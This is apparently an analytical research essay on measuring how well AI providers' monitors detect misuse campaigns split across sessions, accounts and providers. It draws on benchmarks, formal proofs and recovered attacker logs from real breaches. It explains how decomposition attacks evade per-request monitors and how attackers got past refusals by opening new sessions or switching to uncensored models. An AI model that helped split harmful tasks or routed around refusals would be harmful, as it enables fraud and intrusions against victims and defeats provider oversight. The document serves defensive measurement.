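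Pramod and colleagues made copies of the benchmark's attacks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as false alarms, which is reasonable if the attack ends with the refusal. But a split campaign may continue after a refusal, as the Takaichi case showed. Anyone scoring a split-record test has to decide beforehand whether a flag on a refused request counts as a correct detection, because that request may be the best evidence the strictest provider ever gets.

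In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) found a larger gap between partial and pooled records. They collected attacks involving fake login pages and an incendiary device, each split across separate sessions, and mixed them with harmless conversations to make 336 test cases. A detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%. Their own detector, which keeps a running list of what each user has obtained and compares it with lists drawn up by experts, reached 75.0% with the same underlying model.

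Some of those 30 points come from differences between the two detectors other than pooling. A third detector allows a fairer comparison. It collects a user's 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions, and the model gives one verdict on them. Its recall was 72.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from pooling the sessions. Its precision was 94.5%, compared with 96.2% when sessions were judged separately. Both pooled detectors rely on the experts' lists, so they would probably do worse on a kind of attack that the experts had not described.

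Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, introduced an earlier benchmark, BSD, that measures both how much help an attacker gets and how easily a provider can detect the attack. They tested a stateful monitor, which stored up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests from separate conversations and had a language model judge them together. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. Judging stored requests together instead of single requests raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judge was a large general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it was a smaller model specially trained to spot these attacks.

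A provider may thus gain a lot or very little from a longer record, depending on whether its detector can reason about a group of requests. Even when the improved monitor was set to catch 90% of the attacks, fewer than one in five of its alarms were correct in every mix of harmful and harmless requests that the researchers tried. The harmless requests were also about sensitive biology, which makes the test harder than sorting ordinary traffic. BSD separates conversations within one provider's traffic and assumes that a single account connects them all. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies the case where the provider cannot connect them.

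*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between two kinds of detector, but the gap doesn't measure how much recall falls when an attack is split. The researchers modelled 24 campaigns on published incident reports, divided them into separate requests, and reworked the requests until a judge that read one at a time let them through. The test was therefore built so that this judge would fail, and it did no better than chance. Detectors that read a user's linked activity had overall F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.88 to 0.96. These high scores are informative but call for similar caution, because a single AI model wrote the harmless sessions and the detectors may have learned to recognise patterns in its writing.

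The results for individual campaigns in FragBench vary far more than the overall scores. For a campaign with only 16 fragments, no detector had an F1 score above 0.063. This is partly because false alarms from the whole harmless set count against each campaign, which lowers the scores of small campaigns the most. A provider that holds only a few requests from a split campaign would face the same problem. FragBench keeps all of a user's activity in one record and does not divide it between providers.

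### Whether a divided attack still works

A fall in recall matters more if split attacks still work. Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that they can, because some harmful tasks are combinations of harmless ones that a single model with safeguards can solve. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt extended the idea to combinations of models and tested it in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (first posted in June 2024). They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies but often fails. One experiment used 300 tasks that each required a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, completed none of them. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, completed 2% from a single prompt and 3% when it did the work in two stages. Together the two models completed 43%.

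The two-stage attempt with Llama is an important control because it shows that the gain came from adding the second model, not from dividing the task alone. In another experiment, with 130 hacking scripts, the best pair completed 22% and the best single model 11%. Pairing did not always help. Mixtral, a stronger open-weight model, completed 25% of the security-flaw tasks alone and 24% with the smallest Claude 3 model. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that security professionals would have been better judges, but judging errors are unlikely to explain an increase from 3% to 43%.

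Nearly all of these experiments combined one company's model, from Anthropic or OpenAI, with an open-weight model that an attacker could run at home. None tested several commercial providers on one attack. The combination is still a split campaign, and it is difficult to detect because the provider receives only the harmless part. Jones and colleagues measured the attack's success and ran no detector, so their figures don't directly measure recall.

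Capable models would have answered some of the example tasks in this work anyway. To address this, Brown and colleagues generated thousands of questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused, that strong models without such training agreed on, and that weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. When a weak local model divided each question, consulted GPT-5 on the pieces and combined the answers, it got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple choice, and the weak model alone scored close to guessing, so the true gain was much smaller than the difference between these two scores, but still large.

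The gain shrank when the local model was better. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% alone to 78% with GPT-5, while Qwen3-235B stayed at 73%. This is partly bad for detection, because an attacker who gains nothing from a provider has less reason to use one, and a campaign run entirely on local models leaves no fragments for anyone to count. A provider could improve its recall on split campaigns while a growing number of attackers used only local models.

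More recent experiments give similar results with newer models. Isak and Dressman found that the average success rate of their attacks rose from 18.7% in a single request to 37.4% over separate sessions, although two of the nine models showed no meaningful increase. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) paired local models with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, one company at a time. With this help, some local models completed harmful tasks they had failed alone. The study did not measure whether any provider would have noticed.

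### Tests with several commercial providers

Of the experiments described here, Isak and Dressman's comes closest to testing several commercial providers. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all through GitHub Copilot, a coding service that offers models from different companies, but every attack stayed within one model family. They expect attacks that move between families to succeed more often, but leave testing them to future work. None of these experiments gave parts of one attack to two commercial providers and recorded how each provider's own monitoring responded.

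A split-record test cannot fill that gap, because it uses one company's detector for every part. Its estimate of recall could therefore be too low or too high. Suppose that in the 12-step example the three providers' detectors flagged each step they saw with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one provider catches the campaign rises from 23% to 37%, because the best detector's chance of catching it rises by more than the worst one's falls. But attackers choose where to send each step, and recall could fall well below 23% if they sent the conspicuous ones to the provider with the weakest detector. A live test at several providers could measure this, but it would need their consent.

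Until then, a provider can publish its recall on whole, split and pooled records at one stated false-alarm rate, and explain how it split them. The results would show how much one detector depends on context. Estimating overall recall for split campaigns would require further assumptions about the other providers' detectors and the attackers' choices, and the provider's own records contain little evidence about either.

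## Working out what one provider's records cannot show

Some split attacks leave a provider's records exactly as they would be if no attack had taken place, so the provider cannot find these attacks by studying its records more closely. It can still calculate a range that must contain overall recall, but the range is often wide.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose three accounts at one provider each make a single request, and the provider answers all three. One asks for the code for a donation page, another for a thank-you letter and the third for a picture of volunteers. The accounts have different names, payment cards and network addresses.

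In one world, the accounts belong to the gang with the fake charity, which puts the answers together on its own computer and starts collecting money. In the other, they belong to an animal shelter, a school and a church that have never heard of each other. The provider receives the same requests, word for word, at the same times in both worlds, so its records are identical.

Any detector that reads these records gets the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict (provided any random numbers it uses are also the same). If it reports an attack, it is wrong about the strangers, and if it reports nothing, it is wrong about the gang. A better detector or a human investigator with unlimited time would have the same problem, because the two worlds differ only in what happened to the answers after they left the provider. Isak and Dressman similarly argue that when an attack is spread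 over separate sessions, the harm builds up only in the attacker's possession, so there is no shared record to inspect.

The same is true of totals. If 1,000 such trios of requests arrive in a month and the provider answers them all, anywhere from 0 to 1,000 attacks could have succeeded. If a cautious detector blocks 50 of the trios, all 50 blocks could be correct or all 50 mistaken, so precision is as uncertain as recall. A provider that refused every such request would know that no attack had succeeded this way, but not how many it had stopped.

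One objection is that the two worlds are not equally likely, because most people who want a donation page are honest. An analyst who knew what share of trios came from attackers could estimate the number of attacks, but that share is what the analyst is trying to measure, and it cannot be worked out from these records. A better objection is that real attackers are careless and often leave a link between their accounts. The argument does not apply to those attackers, and it cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

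### The formal version

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument for a single service where an attacker can open accounts that the service cannot connect. Their model distinguishes groups of requests that the service can link to each other from groups of requests whose answers end up with the same party. The service sees only the first kind of group.

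Let O be everything the service records. Let Y be 1 if one party obtains all the answers needed for a harmful task, and 0 otherwise. Then:

P(O | one attacker) = P(O | strangers)

P(Y = 1 | one attacker) > P(Y = 1 | strangers) = 0

The proof goes through the requests in order. The first request is the same in both worlds, so the detector makes the same first decision. The records before the second request are then also the same, so the second decision is the same, and so on through the last request. The result requires that no group of linked requests yields all the necessary answers, that the records contain no other way to complete the task, and that the detector sometimes lets the whole set through.

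Sun and colleagues also prove that the service gains nothing here from signals it computes from the same records, such as the model's draft answers, summaries, suspicion scores and even a detector retrained on the traffic. These signals can help the service understand what a request is for, but not who will combine the answers.

A provider's past verdicts have the same limit if its staff based them on the same records, so they can make a bad detector look good. They can also make a good detector look bad, as Lee (2026) shows in *Inference-Layer Security* with a simulated AI service. Lee used a measure that summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the simulation's true answers, but 0.313 against the late and partly wrong labels that the service's staff would have had. One reason is that a correct alarm counts as a mistake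 if nobody has labelled the attacker. Lee chose the simulation's delays and error rates, so the size of the gap is not an estimate for any real provider.

If a service cannot tell attackers from strangers, it can stop attacks only by blocking some strangers too. Sun and colleagues calculate the price for an ideal defender that knows exactly what each request could contribute to a harmful task. To stop a task, this defender has to block at least one piece that the attacker needs, and it does best to choose the piece that the fewest harmless users want. Let D be the number of harmless requests for those cheapest pieces, added up over all tasks, and B the number of harmless requests that the defender is willing to block. If attackers get one attempt and look just like harmless users, then:

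lowest possible attack success = 1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D

In the researchers' data, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests. A defender would have to block 17.5% of these harmless requests to stop every attack. A defender willing to block only 1%, or about 114, would still let 94% of attacks succeed.

The share of harmless requests that must be blocked depends heavily on how harmless customers behave. If they keep returning through accounts the service recognises while attackers always arrive through new ones, the ideal defender can stop every first attempt by blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. This advantage shrinks when attackers can try again. If the defender can block at most 1% of harmless requests, the attack success rate is 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

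### What happened when researchers tested defences

The same researchers built 91 programming tasks with harmful aims and ran them only in a closed test environment. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests, each asking for the same work as some part of an attack. A defence was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of these matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

None of the ten policies tested, which included a baseline with no defence and a privileged policy given exact information about what each request contributed, stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. In the main test, 97.6% of attacks still succeeded against the best acceptable policy. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% succeeded. Results were better when matched harmless requests were scarce. With only one for each request in an attack, one acceptable defence held success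 to about 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% when attackers had up to five attempts.

When the privileged policy added up requests across the whole service, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched harmless requests. When it added them up only within groups that the service could link, it blocked no harmless requests and stopped no attacks. A hypothetical defender that also knew who would combine the answers would stop every attack and block no harmless requests. This follows from the defender's definition and is not an experimental finding, but it shows that the missing information that mattered was who would combine the answers, and that better understanding of individual requests would not have been enough.

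These results are not fully independent of the theory. Sun and colleagues repeatedly changed which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, without changing anything the detector could see. The experiment therefore shows what happens when attackers are indistinguishable from other users, but it does not test whether real attackers are indistinguishable. Four of the defences also used a small language model as judge, and a larger one might have interpreted the requests better.

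The 1% limit is also debatable. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. If the privileged policy blocked a quarter of them, it would block about 0.016% of all harmless requests, which many providers might accept. However, no real provider has that policy's perfect knowledge, and a provider that accepted that rate would still not know how many of its blocks had stopped an attack.

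*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports more encouraging results because the attacks it tested left related traces in different accounts. Its monitor groups similar requests across one service and examines the suspicious groups. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, compared with 75% for a standard monitor at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught about 66%, compared with 55%. Sun and colleagues' own adaptation of this monitor blocked nothing at the setting that met their limits. The two results are compatible because comparing accounts helps a provider a good deal when an attacker's requests resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else's, but very little otherwise.

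### From one service to several

Sun and colleagues' result covers only unlinkable accounts at one service, but their two-worlds argument also applies to several providers because it depends only on the records being identical. If the request for the thank-you letter goes to provider B and the request for the picture goes to provider C, provider A is left with the request for the donation page. Its record is the same whether the other two customers are members of the gang or strangers. No one could tell the two worlds apart using all three records, so provider A cannot do it using one.

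Provider A is worse off than the single service. Suppose the gang pays for all three accounts with the same card. A single service could notice this in its own records, but provider A sees one card on one account, as it would with any honest customer. The providers would have to compare records to find the link. If the gang had used different cards and left no other link, the providers would be no better off than the service in the proof, even if they merged all their records. The merged records would also lack any work done on a private model.

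### Evidence that can separate the two worlds

A provider needs information from outside its own records to find out which world it is in. Sun and colleagues mention reliable links between identities, payment evidence, trusted reports of what happened and evidence of who received the answers. They also suggest making new accounts costly or restricting what customers can do with the model. These two measures may reduce the number of attacks, but by themselves they don't reveal how many there were.

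Each kind of evidence answers only part of the question:

| Outside evidence | What it can establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An identity or payment link between accounts | The same person controls them | Whether that person combined the answers |
| A report from a victim or another company | Harm took place | Which AI accounts contributed to it |
| An indicator from another provider | Fragments at two providers belong together | Whether there are further fragments elsewhere |
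| Logs recovered from an attacker | Which models the attacker used, and for what | How attackers whose logs nobody recovers behave |
| A planted campaign | Every fragment, because the organisers wrote the script | How closely real attacks resemble the script |

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a real case in which OpenAI used evidence from outside its own records. It banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to develop components of malicious software. The model refused openly malicious requests, and OpenAI described some of the code it did supply as "not inherently malicious" unless someone misused it elsewhere. Unlike in the charity example, some requests were suspicious in themselves, but OpenAI could not verify what the users did outside its service. It connected the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because investigators saw the users post evidence of their activities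 in a Telegram channel for such groups. Those posts contained information that was missing from the users' conversations with ChatGPT.

### The range for overall recall

Even without outside evidence, a provider can work out how low or high overall recall could be. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) describes it as deriving bounds on a quantity when the assumptions do not determine its exact value.

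Let s be the share of campaigns that are split, W the within-provider recall and X the recall on split campaigns. Assume for now that W is correct and applies to all campaigns that stay with one provider. Overall recall is then a weighted average:

overall recall = (1 − s) × W + s × X

The provider knows W but not X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives:

lowest overall recall = (1 − s) × W

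highest overall recall = (1 − s) × W + s

If W is 80% and 30% of campaigns are split (s = 30%), the lowest possible value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% and the highest is 56% + 30% = 86%. The range is always s wide, however many attacks the provider used to measure W.

| Share of campaigns that are split | Lowest overall recall | Highest overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 82% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% |
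| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Unknown | 0% | 100% |

The last row follows because s could be anything up to 100%. If every campaign were split, W would contribute nothing to the average and overall recall would equal X. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of s, and it can't be estimated from Anthropic's and OpenAI's case reports because the companies choose which cases to publish.

Assumptions can narrow the range, but they need to be justified. One possible assumption is that splitting a campaign never makes it easier to catch, so X cannot be higher than W. With s at 30%, overall recall would then be between 56% and 80%. This assumption is plausible when attackers divide the work by stages, but less so when they give the same task to several providers. If X were 23%, as in the 12-step example, overall recall would be about 63%. This figure describes one possible scenario and would change under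 different assumptions about the detectors.

W is also uncertain. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older test that makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates bounds on the new test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall. In its data, the "apparent" sensitivity was higher than the true one, and this held under different assumptions about the older test's accuracy. An incomplete list of known attacks can inflate W in the same way. If W is between 60% and 80% and s is 30%, the range for overall recall widens to between 42% and 86%.

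The formula also assumes that every campaign uses at least one provider. If the total includes campaigns run entirely on private models, which no provider can catch, both ends of the range fall. For example, if these make up 10% of all campaigns and the figures for the other 90% are as in the original example, the range is about 50% to 77%. Anyone quoting overall recall should say whether the total includes such campaigns.

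### Why random audits help little

A provider could try to improve its estimate of W by reviewing a random sample of the accounts its detector did not flag. Suppose each attacker has one account, and the provider has caught 400 attackers and has 10 million unflagged accounts. Reviewers examine 10,000 of the unflagged accounts and find no attackers.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain a simple rule that doctors can use when they have seen no complications in a series of operations. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. The rule works because a sample of n would contain no events about 5% of the time if the true rate were 3/n. For the audit, this gives:

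highest rate of missed attackers = 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

highest number of missed attackers = 0.03% × 10 million = 3,000

lowest recall = 400 / (400 + 3,000) = 12%

So 10,000 reviews that find no attackers are compatible with any recall from 12% to 100%. Finding one attacker would not narrow this range much. The best estimate would be 1,000 missed attackers and a recall of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 7% to 94%.

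To show that recall is at least 80%, the provider would have to rule out more than 100 missed attackers. That would take about 300,000 reviews that find no attackers. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 75,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of work for one person. The audit would probably still fail if recall were only slightly above 80%, because the unflagged accounts would include almost 100 attackers and reviewers should expect to find about three of them.

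Reviewers can save time by starting with the accounts that came closest to setting off an alarm. This is a good way to find more attackers, but it gives weaker evidence about how many there are in total. If reviewers check the 10,000 most suspicious of 10 million unflagged accounts, they learn almost nothing about the rest, which will contain most of the attack fragments that look like ordinary work.

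All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every attacker they examine. If they recognise only half, 10,000 reviews count as 5,000, the limit on missed attackers doubles to 6,000 and the lowest recall falls to about 6%. If they recognise one in ten, the limit rises to 30,000 and the lowest recall falls to 1.3%.

A provider can test its reviewers by mixing fragments of known attacks into the accounts they examine. But these fragments are probably easier to recognise than the ones everyone missed, because somebody has already identified them as parts of an attack. Reviewers might have almost no chance of recognising the request for a donation page as part of an attack, and more reviews would not improve that chance.

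## Checking detections against logs recovered from attackers

An attacker's machine is the best record of an unstaged attack split across several AI providers. It can hold sessions with several providers, output from a private model, and the files that the attacker assembled from the answers. An investigator with the gang's computer could recognise the request for a donation page as part of the attack, because the fundraising calendar, the pictures and the thank-you letters would be on the same disk.

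Much of this evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on the user's machine, send requests to the provider's model and carry out the commands it returns. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogs the files that Claude Code, Codex, the coding tool Cursor and a Google agent leave on a machine. These files can include whole conversations, timestamps, project names and settings that list the models in use. Login files may also contain email addresses and account identifiers, which a provider can look up in its own records.

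Some attackers bring several models together in one place. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced attacks on a Mexican transport organisation and several ministries to a server running NextChat, a web page for querying and comparing many companies' models. The attackers had left the server open to the internet, with their prompt history visible.

Account identifiers are especially useful when an attacker uses stolen accounts. Anthropic investigated a Russian-speaking attacker who stole an AI vendor's access keys for several providers' models and used them in attacks on the vendor and on others. Each provider would have seen this activity under the vendor's name, but the attacker's machine could show that one person held all the keys.

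### From recovered files to a score

Analysts first copy the files without altering them and note any gaps. *Lab Notes* (2026), a guide to Claude Code's logs as evidence, points out that anyone who controls a machine can delete or modify its session logs, so analysts then have to authenticate the files. The best check is to compare them with records the attacker could not edit. A provider can confirm that an account sent certain requests at certain times, and a victim can look for the matching connections in its network logs.

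Logs recovered from an attacker may be accurate even if the victim's records don't confirm them. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that a hacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government agencies. The tax authority reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that the electoral institute had found no breach either and that the state of Jalisco denied one. These agencies may have kept poor logs, or the hacker's AI may have recorded successes that never happened. Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts after hearing from Gambit. The bans are good evidence that the conversations were real, but they don't establish what data left each agency's network.

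The analysts next put all the sessions on one timeline. *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* describes software that does this for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, ChatGPT and Gemini. The analysts should convert every timestamp to the same time zone, attach an account identifier to each session where they can, and add any sessions with private models. They also need the dates of the harm, such as the first break-in and the first theft, and the date an outsider first told each provider about the attack.

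With the timeline finished, they can ask each provider about each account:

1. Which requests did your systems flag, and when?
2. Did a person review any of the flags?
3. When did someone at the company first understand what the account holder was doing, and what prompted it?
4. When did you ban the account, and for what reason?
5. Had you linked it to other accounts, or to activity at another provider?

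As with tips, the provider's detector gets credit only for alarms it raised before the outsider's report, not for anything found by searching old records afterward. Analysts could also include the accounts of consenting security researchers to see how often the provider flags people who do similar work legally.

Each campaign then gets a score at every level of detection, from a single flagged request to recognition in time to prevent harm. If a provider doesn't answer, the analysts should record the score as unknown, not as a miss. Suppose they have recovered logs from four campaigns, and providers recognised one, missed one and won't answer about the other two. Recall across the four is then between 25% and 75%.

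### A thousand sessions and ten flags

The largest published set of sessions from one attacker came from a server he had broken into. In June 2026 the server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and gave the copy to a group of malware researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that they found more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions and records of breaches at 14 or more companies.

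According to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, Claude did most of the campaign's technical work, while Codex helped with research, reviewed reports and checked the attacker's own machines. The part of the campaign that ran through OpenAI was therefore much smaller than the part that ran through Anthropic, and probably much harder to recognise.

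The logs contained nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex. Even if each came from a different session, only about 1% of the sessions had a flag. But each provider's fragment contained at least one, so a rule that counts a single flag as a detection would count both fragments and the whole campaign as detected.

That perfect score owes a lot to the number of sessions. If every session had a 1% chance of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in the campaign would be:

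1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%

The chance of at least one flag would be about 10% for an attacker with only ten sessions, and it would take 69 sessions to reach 50%. Splitting an attack leaves each provider with fewer sessions, so a provider that handles only a side task may never see a flag.

A busy customer who has done nothing wrong will collect flags in the same way. OALABS Research triggered several policy violation flags from Claude by building the software it used to read these logs. A provider that investigated every account with at least one flag would have investigated the researchers as well as the attacker.

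Flags also tend to cluster. Most of the policy blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which was too late to prevent the theft, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. An attacker who never asked that question might have gone through 1,000 sessions with very few flags.

### What a local log leaves out

The ten flags are the ones that reached the attacker's machine. A provider can run other checks on its own computers and keep the results private. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for suspicious hacking activity in Codex, according to VPN Central. Anthropic rates how dangerous an attacker is by combining the output of its safety classifiers with threat intelligence and looking at activity across its chat website, Claude Code and its API for software developers. None of this would appear in a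 session log, so either company could have had hundreds of further alarms about this attacker or none.

The policy violations recorded in the log do not include every refusal. Codex recorded only one violation, but it turned down several requests in ordinary conversation, including one to scan a live target without authorisation. Analysts need to read the conversations to find such refusals and count them separately. They should be equally careful when an account's sessions stop abruptly, because the provider may have banned the account or the attacker may have stopped using it.

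Help Net Security's coverage includes no statement from Anthropic or OpenAI about what they had detected, so we can't tell whether either company had recognised its fragment of the campaign before the researchers published. Overall recall for this campaign could therefore be 0% or 100%.

The attacker's copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer, so the logs also include the developer's innocent work designing websites. An intruder got into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February somebody copied the whole installation to a machine that the attacker controlled. If 200 of 1,000 sessions were the developer's, excluding them would raise the flagged share only from 1% to 1.25%. The effect on other measures could be larger. An analyst who labelled everything in the account as an attack would count 200 harmless sessions as misses. The analyst would also credit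 a provider with catching the attacker if it had banned the account in January, before the intrusion.

The working directory also held archives of other stolen Claude installations, so Anthropic may have seen this one man as several unrelated customers. To score detection by account, the analysts would need identifiers from every archive.

### The Mexican government breaches

Gambit found its evidence, including an extensive set of publicly accessible Claude conversations, while searching the internet for traces of recent attacks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that the recovered servers held a total of 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, which led to 5,317 commands by the AI and the compromise of nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

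A flag rate per session is a poor way to compare campaigns, as these counts show. The average session in the Mexican campaign contained 32 prompts and 156 commands. One flag would amount to 3% of the sessions but only 0.09% of the prompts. The attacker in the OALABS case used about thirty times as many sessions to breach 14 companies, so the same number of flags would have produced a rate per session about one-thirtieth as high.

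The recovered files also show how the attacker divided the work between AI models, which no provider could have reconstructed from its own records. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 of the files, mostly scripts, while investigating the part of the campaign aimed at a water utility in Monterrey. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude handled the planning and built the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attacker collected and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude also tried to get from the utility's office network into its industrial systems but failed.

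Anthropic told reporters that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and that Claude had refused some of the hacker's demands. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. It also thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Claims Journal does not quote either company on what it had detected before learning of Gambit's claims.

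OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Dragos' finding that GPT models processed the stolen data, unless the statement covers only the requests that OpenAI recognised as violations. A request to summarise a table in Spanish may not look like a violation. A provider can therefore truthfully report that it refused every attempt it identified, even while its model does useful work for the attacker. Providers' lists of their own detections usually have this problem, and here the recovered files reveal it.

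| Level of detection | Breaches of 14 companies | Mexican government breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged or refused | 10 policy flags, plus some refusals by Codex | Some refusals by both providers' models |
| Accounts banned | Not known | Yes, at both providers |
| Fragments recognised without outside help | Not known | Not known |
| Fragments linked | By outside researchers | By outside researchers |
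| Campaign stopped before data theft | No | No |

Overall recall depends on the row for unaided recognition, which is empty for both campaigns. The bans in Mexico appear to have come late. Dragos dates Gambit's recovery of the material to late February, after the attacks had ended, so any bans that Gambit prompted could not have prevented the thefts.

As the investigation went on, Gambit revised its account of how long the activity lasted from about a month to about two and a half months. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, while Check Point Research describes a single operator. This disagreement affects a count of attackers but not a count of campaigns.

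Check Point Research contrasts the Mexican case with the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic caught through its own monitoring. Anthropic published no technical indicators for that campaign, and independent researchers disputed its account. In the Mexican case, outsiders have the attacker's files but not the providers' detection records. A complete measurement needs both for the same campaign, and no published case has both.

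### Refusals, new models and doubtful cases

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected logs from many attackers. Its researchers studied files that users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had exposed by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The group's August 2026 report describes individual cases and gives no overall detection rate, but it is useful to anyone scoring such logs because many of the cases are hard to classify.

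One Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. As in the Takaichi case, the first provider could count the refusal as a success. No other provider was involved if the uncensored model ran on the attacker's own hardware, but if a company hosted it, that company held the larger fragment of the attack and should be included in the count.

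A refusal can also come too late. Another user was building software to knock websites offline and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. In a ransomware case from Gambit, Claude stopped work after recognising a live system that the operator had no confirmed permission to enter, but the operator got the work done in a new session. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that this operator used Claude Code in intrusions at six organisations in late June 2026.

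Some recovered machines contain no conversations. Cisco Talos found one French-speaking operator's instruction files, tools and stolen data from 54 targets, but no transcript. Analysts can tell that AI was involved and that harm followed, but they have no list of requests for a provider to check. On a Turkish-speaking operator's server, they found conversations with an AI and a network that used up to 582 hijacked machines to mine cryptocurrency, but nothing in the conversations connected the AI to the mining software. If the attacker built that software without AI, no provider could have detected it, and counting it as a miss would make recall look too low.

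Gambit's other two cases raise the same issue. The Zerofot operation collected 2,975 working keys and passwords from 1,742 victims' machines between 5 April and 23 May 2026. It used tools built with both Codex and Claude Code, so at least two providers held fragments of the operation. The second operation, RAGE, consulted a DeepSeek model while it ran. Many of its scripts also appear to be AI-written, but style alone isn't enough to tell which model wrote them, and the number of fragments is unknown.

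Recovered logs are good evidence of what somebody did, but intent is harder to establish, and permission usually depends on a contract that isn't on the disk. One workspace in the Talos collection belonged to an apparently legitimate researcher, who was working within the written rules of a company's bug-hunting programme and had catalogued more than 40 findings. Another set of 64 sessions came from a Portuguese-speaking tester in Brazil. Some of the evidence pointed to paid consultancy, and some to password attacks on systems outside the agreed target.

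Analysts can handle doubtful cases by calculating recall for each way of labelling them. Suppose a provider recognised four of seven clear attacks and one of three doubtful cases. If the doubtful case it recognised was innocent and the other two were attacks, recall is 4 out of 9, or 44%. If the one it recognised was an attack and the other two were innocent, recall is 5 out of 8, or 63%. Leaving out the doubtful cases would give 57% and hide the uncertainty.

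### How far recovered logs represent other attackers

Investigators get these logs because attackers make mistakes. The man in the OALABS case ran his agents on a server he had broken into, asked Claude to help with his résumé, and confirmed to Claude his home network address. Unit 42 considers such lapses the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. Any collection of recovered logs will therefore include few careful attackers.

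If carelessness also makes attackers easier for a provider to catch, the measured recall will be too high, possibly by a lot. Suppose that one attacker in ten is careless, and that providers recognise 80% of careless attackers and 20% of careful ones. True recall is 26%. If nine out of ten recovered logs come from careless attackers, measured recall will be 74%. An analyst could correct for this if the real proportions of careless and careful attackers were known, but they aren't.

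Like tips from outsiders, recovered logs leave out many of the attacks that a provider caught fastest, which makes its recall look too low. This omission probably has more effect on measures of the provider's speed, while the attackers' carelessness probably has more effect on measures of how well the provider can identify an attacker. Too few cases have been published to test this.

How much can be recovered also depends on the software the attacker used. Coding agents keep detailed logs on the user's machine, while someone who types into a provider's website may leave little more than a browser history. Installed apps may encrypt the conversations they store, and the software in *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* cannot decrypt those that ChatGPT's desktop app stores on newer Macs. Recovered logs will therefore overrepresent hackers who use coding agents and underrepresent fraudsters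 and propagandists who use ordinary chat windows.

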